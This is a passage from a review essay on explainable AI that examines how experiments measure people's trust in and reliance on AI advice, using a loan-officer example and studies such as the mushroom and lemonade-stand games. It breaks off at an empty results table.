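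The group gives three criteria for judging whether a model is fair. In the bank's case, independence would mean approving the same proportion of applicants from every ethnic group. Separation would mean that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and likewise for those who would default. Sufficiency would mean that the same proportion of approved applicants repay in every group. A model can't in general satisfy all three, so the bank has to choose between them, and an explanation of the model can't show which choice is right.

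Explanations can also do damage. They may reveal private information from a model's training data or show an attacker how to fool the model. The group also mentions research in which post-hoc methods produced fair-looking explanations of unfair models. They cite it alongside work on reducing bias, but it reads better as a warning. An applicant who saw such an explanation would trust the bank more and have less reason to complain, even though the bank had treated her unfairly.

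Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, give explanations a larger role. They argue that XAI can be used to secure fairness, robustness, privacy and security as well as transparency, and call it an essential foundation for every part of responsible AI. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier survey, since XAI can be essential without being enough. The papers differ mainly in emphasis, most clearly on privacy, where Barredo Arrieta and colleagues spend many pages on the risk that explanations will expose personal data.

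### Later work and the missing user tests

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed explanation methods and their aims. They ran no experiments and did not set out to collect evidence on whether people follow AI advice more often, or more wisely, when it comes with an explanation. Their table of goals can't show this either, because a paper can appear under trustworthiness without having tested anyone's trust.

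Barredo Arrieta and colleagues listed what researchers should measure, including how useful and satisfying an explanation is, how much it improves a person's mental model, and how it affects performance, trust and reliance. They concluded that the field needed more general and quantifiable measures, and left it to the research community to design them.

In the meantime, they suggested that psychology could help researchers create "objectively convincing" explanations. For instance, people prefer to hear why a model chose one answer instead of another, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and are content with a few main causes. This advice is useful for making explanations that people like, but it could backfire when the AI is wrong. If the bank's system wrongly recommends a refusal, a more convincing explanation will make the officer less likely to override it.

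Three of the twelve researchers, Javier Del Ser, Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez and Francisco Herrera, later joined Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) in writing a survey subtitled *What we know and what is left to attain Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The subtitle suggests that trustworthiness, previously one of nine goals, had become the field's overall goal. Ali and colleagues still emphasized audiences. After examining 410 articles from January 2016 to October 2022, they recommended tailoring the content of explanations to particular types of user.

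Del Ser and Herrera also co-wrote a more self-critical paper with 17 others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) sets out 27 open problems, including the relationship between XAI and trustworthiness. Some researchers treat trustworthiness as a main goal of explanations, while others treat explainability as one component of a trustworthy system. Others are interested in whether explanations change people's beliefs about a system. Longo and colleagues think researchers must agree on what these terms mean before anyone can specify the relationship.

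They also set a higher standard for explanations than the 2019 survey did. They argue that explaining how a model works will not give users the right amount of trust unless the explanation also covers whether the model is accurate, safe, lawful and fair. The loan officer, for example, might see a note that the system has often been wrong about new businesses, next to the chart of what influenced its prediction. They also propose that less trustworthy systems should come with longer justifications for their decisions. That seems risky, because a long justification could make a poor system more persuasive.

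The largest change concerns user testing. Longo and colleagues report a review of 127 works on counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which had evaluated the explanations with people. Researchers who do involve people usually treat them as passive recipients and hardly ever test what they do with an explanation. Longo and colleagues also criticise existing studies for unrepresentative samples, poor reproducibility and inappropriate statistics, and conclude that these studies provide "no solid evidence" that XAI methods are useful. Del Ser and Herrera, who had asked for better measures in 2019, co-authored this conclusion four years later, though with seventeen co-authors it is impossible to say how much of the wording was theirs.

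The manifesto calls for computer scientists to work with psychologists and agree on standard procedures for user studies. It also suggests adding virtual participants, AI programs that play users with different backgrounds and preferences. This could make it cheaper to test many kinds of explanation. But researchers could learn about real loan officers from a virtual one only if they had first compared the decisions of both. That comparison would require the same kind of experiments with people that the field had too few of.

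## How can an experiment tell whether a user acted on AI advice?

A loan officer who refuses a loan after the AI advises refusal might have refused it anyway. To find out, researchers usually ask for her decision before they show her the advice.

### Answers before and after the advice

In the standard design, a participant reads a case, answers a question about it, sees the AI's advice, and then answers the same question again. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and they also use it to study how people take advice from each other. To test explanations, researchers randomly assign participants to see either the advice alone or the advice with an explanation, and compare how the two groups revise their answers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected answers both before and after the advice.

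Suppose the officer judges 100 past applications in this way. As in the earlier example, she is right about 70 on her own and the AI is right about 80. They are both right about 60 and both wrong about 10, so they disagree about the other 30. The AI is right in 20 of those disagreements and she is right in 10. After seeing the advice, she switches in 16 of the 20 cases where the AI was right and in 4 of the 10 where it was wrong, and ends with 82 correct decisions. Researchers could describe her behaviour with any of these measures:

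| Measure | Formula | The officer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

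The agreement rate overstates her dependence on the AI, because 70 of the 90 matches were there before she saw any advice. Simple counts of over-reliance have the same problem. Her final decision matches wrong advice 14 times, but in 10 of those cases she had already made the same mistake. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measured appropriate reliance only in cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI.

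Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two rates in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. Researchers need both rates because an explanation might make the officer switch more often whether or not the AI is right. Her relative AI reliance would then rise and her relative self-reliance would fall, and anyone who reported only the first would call the explanation a success. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which uses the design to study advice from language models, combines the two rates into a ratio. It divides the share of right advice that a person switches to by the share of wrong advice that she switches to. The officer's ratio is 80% ÷ 40% = 2, so she is twice as likely to switch when the AI is right. A ratio of 1 would mean that she couldn't tell right advice from wrong.

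These rates work best for yes-or-no questions, where one side of every disagreement must be right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applied them to a choice between a common cold, influenza and dengue. If the participant says cold, the AI says influenza and the patient has dengue, the case counts towards neither rate, even if the participant then switches to influenza.

### Weight of advice and the two-stage model

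When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is then the weight of advice, which Scharowski and colleagues suggest as a measure of reliance:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If the officer first puts the risk of default at 40%, the AI estimates 80% and she then revises her estimate to 60%, the weight is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The formula gives no value if her first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values if the two are close. For example, moving from 50% to 60% after advice of 52% gives a weight of 5. Researchers usually cap the weight at 1.

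An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that three people in ten adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) proposed a model that separates these two patterns. In their model, a person first decides whether to use the advice at all (activation), then decides how far to move toward it (integration).

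They recruited more than 1,100 people online. In the main experiments, 436 participants in the United States judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Each participant did one of these tasks for 32 cases, answering by moving a slider between two options. Half the participants thought the advice came from an AI and half thought it came from people, but both groups got the same advice, based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants. This isolated the effect of the label, but the experiments tested beliefs about AI without using an AI.

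The label affected how often people changed their answers. In three of the tasks, they did so more often after "AI" advice than after human advice (52.3% against 46.0% of cases in the painting task, for example). In the sarcasm task, they did so less often after AI advice (34.0%) than after human advice (39.8%). This fits participants' expectation that an AI would do better than an average person at every task except sarcasm. When people did change their answers, the weight they gave to the advice did not differ significantly between the two labels.

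The group also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This time the advice actually came from a neural network. The dermatologists changed their answers in about 30% of cases however the advice was labeled, and those with more years of practice did so less often. None of these experiments included explanations. Experiments that do could use the two-stage model to test whether an explanation persuades more people to consider the advice, or makes those who already consider it shift their answers further toward it.

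### Higher accuracy without better judgement

Checking whether people make more correct decisions with explanations can't replace these measures, because accuracy can rise for an uninteresting reason. Accuracy is still important, and Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 experiments reported it.

Suppose the AI is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a user follows 70% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. On average, the user makes 52.5 correct decisions by following right advice (70% of 75) and 7.5 by rejecting wrong advice (30% of 25), for a total of 60. If an explanation persuades the user to follow 80% of both right and wrong advice, these figures become 60 and 5, for a total of 65. The user's accuracy rises by five percentage points, although the user is no better at telling right advice from wrong.

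Suppose an AI gives the right advice in 75 of 100 two-option cases. A user who follows a share *f* of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, makes 75*f* + 25(1 − *f*), or 25 + 50*f*, correct decisions. Anything that makes this user more compliant will therefore raise accuracy, up to the 75 that the AI would get alone. A confident tone might do this as well as an explanation. A user who follows 80% of the right advice but only 60% of the wrong advice gets 70 cases right. This user accepts 75% of the advice overall, but accepting 75% indiscriminately would give only 62.5 correct decisions on average.

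Something like this seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that they helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

### The effect of answering first

Asking for an initial answer may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Someone who has already committed to an answer might defend it or compare it with the advice more carefully. Most real systems show their advice immediately, so results from the standard design may not apply to them. But without an initial answer, researchers can't calculate a switch rate or Schemmer's two rates, because they don't know what the participant would have answered alone.

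Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared the two workflows directly. They recruited 300 people through the website Prolific and analysed the results of 298. Participants imagined that they worked in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted correctly for 11 students and incorrectly for 4. About half the participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and the rest saw it immediately. Some participants in each group also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction.

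In the new experiment, participants who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting a wrong prediction, with or without explanations. Earlier research had suggested that answering first would protect people from wrong advice. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which it reduced over-reliance, and a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first. Boredom doesn't easily explain the new result, because participants who didn't care would probably have kept their first answer to save the effort of reconsidering. The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a student were more open to another opinion.

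The workflow also changed what explanations did to trust, which participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 at the end:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the prediction at once | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Answered first | 3.20 | 3.34 |

The differences are small, but an experimenter who used only one workflow could have concluded that explanations raise trust or that they lower it, depending on the workflow. The result on over-reliance rests on four wrong predictions about four students, so it needs repeating on other tasks before anyone treats it as a general rule. It is already enough to cast doubt on comparisons between experiments with different workflows.

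Researchers can have a separate group do the task without any AI, then compare its average decisions with those of the group that gets AI advice. This avoids making anyone answer twice, but researchers won't know which individuals changed their minds.

### What questionnaires miss

A trust questionnaire is much easier to run than any of these designs, but people can trust a system without relying on it, and vice versa. Scharowski and colleagues therefore warn researchers against inferring one from the other. They cite a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and others in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

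Recent experiments find only a loose connection between trust and reliance. In Spillner and colleagues' study, reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a stronger correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire answers and how often they followed an AI's recommendations. Squaring these figures shows that trust scores accounted for about 6% of the differences between people in agreement in the first study, and about 18% of the differences in following advice in the second.

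Trusting an AI and following its advice can also depend on different things. Spillner and colleagues found that participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject more highly trusted the AI more, but did not follow its advice more often. Perhaps they trusted it because it tended to agree with them.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested whether questionnaires could at least identify the better of two explanations. They also tested a common shortcut called a proxy task, in which participants predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. The radiologists in the DARPA programme did a proxy task when they predicted an algorithm's answer about a chest image.

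In the first experiment, Mechanical Turk participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with its true fat content, and predicted whether a simulated AI would classify the meal as above a certain fat percentage. For half the meals, the explanation was four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time. The researchers analysed the answers of 183 people.

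In the second experiment, 102 different people had to judge the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw both kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues obtained these results for the two kinds:

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
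| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar plates, but people who made decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have misjudged which version users would prefer. Asking the decision makers would have led the designer to choose the list, which made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

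The paper's case against questionnaires is weaker than its title suggests. Participants' accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation only when the AI was wrong, not overall. Adding explanations raised both trust, from 3.17 to 3.56, and accuracy, from 68% to 74%. The accuracy gain is hard to interpret, because if the AI was right 75% of the time here too, participants could have done as well by agreeing with everything it suggested.

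Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task gave misleading results because it forced people to study the explanations, whereas people making decisions could skim them. A third study gives this some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people doing the proxy task had. Talking may have made them pay more attention, but eleven people are too few to be sure.

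### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Researchers who use Schemmer's two rates or simple counts of over-reliance judge people by whether the advice turned out to be right. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks this is incoherent. In a December 2023 discussion on a statistics blog, she imagined a person who correctly judges that an AI is more likely to be right than they are, and follows its advice, which turns out to be wrong. Most researchers would call this over-reliance, although the person made the best decision they could. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who founded the blog, compared it to accepting an even bet that a fair die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, which is a good bet even if the die lands on 5.

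Hullman and three colleagues developed the objection into a method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu et al., 2024). They compare a real user with an imaginary one who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. Both choose between the real user's first answer and the AI's answer.

Suppose that, of the loan officer's 30 disagreements with the AI, 20 concern established businesses, where the AI is right in 17, and 10 concern new ventures, where she is right in 7. An ideal decision maker with only these odds to go on would follow the AI on established businesses and the officer on new ventures. They would be correct in 24 of the disagreements and in 84 cases overall, including the 60 where both the officer and the AI were right. They would still follow wrong advice three times and reject right advice three times. These six cases count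 as over-reliance and under-reliance under the usual definitions, but nobody with the same information could have reliably avoided them.

Guo and colleagues call the ideal score of 84 the rational benchmark. Their rational baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here it is 80, so the most that the officer and the AI can gain by working together is four correct decisions. To find out why a user falls short of the benchmark, they also calculate the best score anyone could get while switching to the AI exactly as often as the user does. They then define two kinds of loss:

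- Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the user's switch rate) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)
- Discrimination loss = (best score at the user's switch rate − user's actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

The officer switched in 20 of 30 disagreements, which is the ideal rate, so her reliance loss is zero. But she scored 82 instead of 84 because she sometimes switched in the wrong cases, so her discrimination loss is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. If she had switched in all 30, she would have scored 80, and the whole shortfall would have come from relying on the AI too often.

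The two losses need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is may help if they follow it too often or too rarely. To reduce discrimination loss, they need to know where the AI is likely to fail. LIME and SHAP describe how a model uses the facts of a case, not how often it is right about such cases.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision maker could hardly have improved on it. The experiment could therefore show whether people followed the AI, but it was a poor test of whether they could add anything. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected,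 but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

The third experiment, also from 2021, is relevant to the dispute about workflows. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to estimate whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the advice came closer to relying on it the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. The participants in Spillner and colleagues' study might show a similar pattern, but nobody has analysed their results this way.

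The benchmark is harder to calculate than a switch rate. When every case is a different text, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right about similar cases, and if they calculate the benchmark from the results alone, they give the ideal decision maker something close to hindsight. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a second estimate that groups similar cases and gives a lower benchmark. The method also covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't yet apply when someone moves a numerical estimate part of the way towards the AI's.

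Despite this criticism, the older measures can still help test explanations. If two randomly assigned groups see the same cases and the same advice, and the group that also sees explanations follows wrong advice more often, the explanations probably caused the difference. But counting how often people followed wrong advice doesn't show how often it was unreasonable to follow it.

### Payment, stakes and feedback

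The officer can lose her job over a bad loan, while most participants in these experiments lose nothing if they answer wrongly. Raees and Papangelis note that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when getting the right answer is worth the effort of checking. Participants who earn a flat fee have little reason to check, so flat-fee experiments may exaggerate over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues paid everyone £3 regardless of their answers, and Buçinca and colleagues paid their decision makers $5.

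A bonus for correct answers helps, but it has to cover the answers participants give before the advice as well as those they give after it. Vodrahalli and colleagues paid a bonus based on both. If they had rewarded only the final answers, participants could have rushed the first ones and waited for the AI, which would have made the advice look more influential than it was.

A bonus for accuracy also penalizes every mistake equally, but in real decisions some mistakes are usually worse than others. If a default costs the bank five times what it earns from a repaid loan, the officer should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above one in six, even though most applicants just above that line would repay. An experiment that paid her for correctly predicting whether each applicant would default would test a different decision.

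Neither Vodrahalli and colleagues nor Spillner and colleagues told participants after each case whether they had been right. Spillner and colleagues wanted to keep this information from affecting trust. Without feedback, people can judge the AI by little except its explanations and their own opinions, so explanations may influence them more than they would after months of seeing the AI succeed and fail. The officer would get some feedback at work, but only about the loans she granted. According to Raees and Papangelis, researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time.

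The AI is often unrealistic too. Seven of the 22 experiments in their review used a simulated system, which lets researchers control how often the advice is wrong, but they must also decide what the explanations reveal. Spillner and colleagues chose the AI's mistakes at random and then listed facts that supported each prediction, so their explanations couldn't expose a systematic weakness. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, the simulated AI made mistakes by misrecognising food, and a careful reader could notice this from the explanations. When it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the similar plates shown as an explanation contained the wrong dish.

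## Do explanations make people trust and follow AI recommendations?

Explanations tend to make people say they trust an AI slightly more, but they have no consistent effect on whether people follow its advice. Most of the evidence below comes from five papers in which members of the public received recommendations about students, mushrooms, speed dates and other everyday subjects. The AI was a small prediction model or a script the researchers wrote, and none of the experiments tested a language model answering factual questions. Four of the five papers predate 2025, so they tested older systems than people use now.

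### What people say about their trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024, mainly of AI that doesn't generate text or images. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the relationship "moderate" in the abstract but "weak" in the results section. "Weak" is more accurate, because the scale they cite puts moderate correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

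The results also varied considerably between studies, and Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of that variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their estimate of the size of those differences implies that the true correlation in a new study would usually lie between 0 and 0.4, so explainability and trust may be almost unrelated in some settings.

A correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust. It can come from studies that give explanations to some people and not to others, or from surveys that ask everyone how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it. In surveys, people who like the system may rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis combined all their studies into a single figure without separating these designs. A third of the studies also measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation, which makes the results harder to combine.

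Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used both designs in one experiment, and the two produced very different results. They recruited 286 people through Mechanical Turk to read short paragraphs about imaginary people and answer multiple-choice questions about what those people would prefer or do. A virtual agent, pictured as a small robot, suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Participants were randomly assigned to eight groups. One group got no explanations, and the others each got a different kind, such as a decision tree, a counterfactual, similar past cases or a probability for each answer. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so they tested people's responses to polished examples rather than to the output of real software.

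At the end, participants rated the agent's explainability on a 30-item questionnaire and their trust in the agent on another. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.56), but trust hardly depended on which explanations people had seen, or on whether they had seen any. The average trust score was 63.1 in the group without explanations and between 60.5 and 66.2 in the other seven. Trust was lower in four of those seven groups than in the group without explanations, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

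Silva and colleagues took the correlation as confirmation that "an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy". Comparing their randomly assigned groups gives little support for this. People who received no explanations still gave the agent an average explainability score of 158, compared with 145 from people who saw probabilities. The questionnaire probably measured, at least in part, how much people liked the agent. But each group had only about 36 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on trust. The researchers also told participants that a different agent gave each answer, so participants had no single system to get used to.

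In *AI Trust*, de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) found that one kind of explanation raised people's trust in an AI. They had 211 people from Prolific play an online game about mushrooms. Players read a description of each of 12 mushrooms, including its smell and colours, and saw an AI's recommendation to eat or avoid it. After each choice, they learned whether they had chosen well. Everyone played twice, once with a model that was 96% accurate in tests and once with one that was only 60% accurate because the researchers had reversed 30% of the labels in its training data. About a third of the players saw a LIME chart with each recommendation, a third saw a counterfactual and a third saw no explanation.

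Players rated the AI on eight qualities, such as how reliable and capable it was, and the researchers averaged these into a trust score from 0 to 7. The score was 4.98 with LIME, 4.60 with counterfactuals and 4.50 without explanations. Only the increase with LIME was significant. The researchers also used a single question to ask how much players trusted the AI, and there the gap between LIME and no explanation was about the same size but not significant. LIME seems to have raised trust in the inaccurate model about as much as in the accurate one.

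Trust can also depend on things that an explanation of a model leaves out. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which local people helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, not a company that wanted to profit from it.

### Whether people follow the advice

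In Silva and colleagues' experiment, the kind of explanation had no detectable effect on how often people accepted the agent's suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. People who rated the agent as more explainable trusted it more, but they did not accept its suggestions more often.

The mushroom players' behaviour was more interesting. The table shows how often they followed the AI's recommendations:

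| | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| LIME chart | 93% | 75% |
| Counterfactual | 84% | 81% |
| No explanation | 84% | 84% |

Players without explanations followed the two models equally often, although they learned after every mushroom whether they had chosen well. Players with LIME charts followed the accurate model more often than the other groups, and the inaccurate one less often. A researcher who combined the two games would have found that LIME made no difference to behaviour, because these effects cancel out.

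Players who saw LIME charts reported more trust in the inaccurate model than players who saw no explanation, but they followed it less. The paper's abstract says that explanations seem to cause "overreliance" when a system's performance is in doubt, but this fits only the questionnaire answers, not the players' choices. A designer who read only those answers might have removed the charts for making people too trusting.

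De Brito Duarte and colleagues suggest that the LIME charts helped because they also showed how uncertain each recommendation was. If so, a plain statement of uncertainty might have worked as well. The researchers measured only the agreement rate, so the results don't show how many players changed their minds because of the AI, or whether they overrode it on the mushrooms it got wrong.

Risk also affected the players' stated trust more than their behaviour. In a high-risk version of the game, a second poisonous mushroom killed the player's character. Players of this version gave the inaccurate model a trust score of 3.68, compared with 4.41 in the low-risk version, but they followed its recommendations about equally often (79% and 81%). The danger was imaginary, and people might have behaved differently if they had something real to lose.

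In another game, players could win or lose small amounts of money. Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, had 449 people from Mechanical Turk run a virtual lemonade stand for 14 days. Each day, players saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then chose how many cups to make. Unsold lemonade was wasted. From the third day, after players had chosen, an adviser recommended a number of cups, and they could switch to it or keep their own.

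Players got advice of the same quality whichever group they were in, and only the sentence that presented it varied. One group read that the advice came from a human expert. The other four read that it came from an algorithm, with one of these explanations:

- No explanation.
- The algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands.
- It used those data, the player's own previous sales and market demand.
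- It used several years of data and was 90% certain of its recommendation.

These explanations gave much less detail than a LIME chart does. They were also made up, since for the first few days the adviser simply gave the number of cups that customers would want.

When the adviser first appeared, 73% of the players who read about its 90% certainty took the advice, compared with an average of 57% in the other algorithm groups. The sentences about data made no detectable difference, so only a claim about how often the algorithm would be right made people more willing to follow it at the start. This advantage had disappeared after four days of perfect advice. By then, 85.5% of all players were taking the advice, and those without an explanation were, if anything, slightly more likely to take it than those who had read about the 90% certainty.

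Convenience had a larger effect than any of the explanations. On the eleventh day, Ben David and colleagues added a button that let the adviser decide without showing the player its recommendation. The share of players who used the adviser, either through the button or in the old way, rose from 66% on the tenth day to 94%.

On the last day, the researchers asked players how much they would pay to keep the adviser. Players who had seen no explanation offered 1.0 coins on average, while those who had seen any of the three explanations offered 1.8. A coin was worth two US cents, so the difference was about 1.6 cents. It is large in relative terms and suggests that people valued advice more when they were given some account of where it came from. But once the researchers allowed for players' age, gender and questionnaire answers, those who had seen explanations were not significantly more likely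 to keep using the adviser.

### How closely people read explanations

None of these experiments shows whether people took in the explanations or only noticed that they were there. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, have better evidence because they recorded how long people took. They used the same task as in their 2026 experiment, in which people predict whether university students will graduate or drop out. The 283 people in the analysis, all recruited through Prolific, made their own prediction, then saw the AI's and answered again. Each judged 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them.

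Some participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw how much each fact about the student had counted toward it, shown as either red and green highlighting in the table of facts, a bar chart or written text.

When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 43% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and gave up a correct answer 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but they could have done about as well by always agreeing with the AI, which was right 73% of the time.

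These rates include the people who saw no explanation. Spillner and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each type of explanation affected switching. Compared with no explanation, the written text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the bar chart by 4.9, while highlighting had no significant effect. The paper describes people as 6.5 times "as likely" to switch, which exaggerates the difference because odds are not probabilities. If a person would have switched in 30% of cases without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises this to 74%, or about two and a half times as often. The estimates are also very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 2 to 22 for the text and 1.2 to 21 for the bar chart.

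The formats are also hard to compare because the researchers tested them in two rounds. The first covered the no-explanation and highlighting conditions, and the second covered the text and bar chart. Between rounds, they replaced a scripted AI with a real, deliberately weakened model. The text and bar chart may well have been more persuasive, but some of the difference could have come from the change of AI or from differences between the participants in each round.

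The large effect of the text applied mainly to people who had no experience with AI. For those who had some, it multiplied the odds of switching by only about 1.8. The next table compares some of the switch rates:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53% | 59% |

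People without experience who read the text switched in about three-quarters of disagreements, whether or not the AI was right. The text seems to have persuaded them without helping them judge the advice. Experienced people who read the text were more selective, but experienced people who saw bar charts switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The researchers did not test the differences between these groups statistically, and each group saw only a few wrong predictions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

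Across all formats, people with experience followed wrong advice less often than people without it (32% against 40%), but they also followed right advice slightly less often (47% against 51%). Much of the effect of experience may have been general scepticism.

Participants made half of their final decisions in less than 5.9 seconds, including the time they spent looking at the prediction and any explanation. They took about 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times with the bar chart and 4 times with the text. Some of the extra time with the text is just the time it takes to read a paragraph. They also decided about twice as fast when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

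To check whether participants were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. They had little reason to read on, though, because the instruction came with the easiest student in the set and the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer. Participants who decided quickly did no worse. They were right 75% of the time when they took under two seconds and 67% when they took more than twenty, perhaps because they spent longer on the hard cases.

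If people barely read the explanations, the persuasive formats may have worked partly by looking thorough. Spillner and colleagues compare this to their own use of language models, where they often notice that an answer has a source without checking it. They can't confirm this from decision times alone. Eye-tracking software would show more directly what people read, but people who had to install it would know they were being watched and might read more carefully than usual.

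### Accuracy and visible mistakes

Explanations generally had smaller effects than the AI's accuracy or the mistakes people saw it make. In the mushroom game, players gave the accurate model a trust score of 5.34 and the inaccurate one 4.05, a difference of 1.29 points. Adding LIME charts made a difference of 0.48 points, and adding counterfactuals 0.10. However, this comparison depends on how much the researchers changed each factor. Raising accuracy from 60% to 96% is a very large improvement, and few designers could choose between doing that and adding a chart.

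In the lemonade game, players followed the adviser less after a single visible failure. On the seventh day, the forecast was sunny and the adviser told everyone to make ten cups, the maximum. It rained and nobody bought any. The next day, the share of players who took the advice fell from 85.5% to 61%, reversing nearly all of the increase since the adviser first appeared. Two days later, after more good advice, the share had recovered only to 66%.

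Adoption fell less after the failure among players given the more detailed explanations. It fell by 41% of its previous level among players without an explanation, by 21% among those who had read about the 90% certainty and by 16% among those who had read about previous sales and market demand. Part of the reason is that the group without explanations had followed the advice more often before the failure. On the day after the failure, the two groups with detailed explanations followed the advice more often than the group without, but the difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Ben David and colleagues also compared many groups on many days, so a few of their results could easily be due to chance.

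It was in the players' interest to keep using this adviser after it gave bad advice, because its advice became good again. If it had kept failing, an explanation that persuaded people to stay with it would have cost them money.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared giving people explanations with showing them outcomes. In two experiments, 1,511 people from Mechanical Turk and Prolific read facts about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then revised their estimates after seeing a prediction from a model that was 79% accurate in tests. They could earn up to $5 extra for accuracy. Some participants saw a SHAP chart of the facts that mattered most to the model in general, some saw a LIME chart for the particular couple, and others saw neither.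 Some people in each group also learned the actual outcome after each couple.

The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, meaning how far people moved their estimates towards the AI's. The figures below are the midpoints of their confidence intervals, in standard deviations:

| Effect on weight of advice | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
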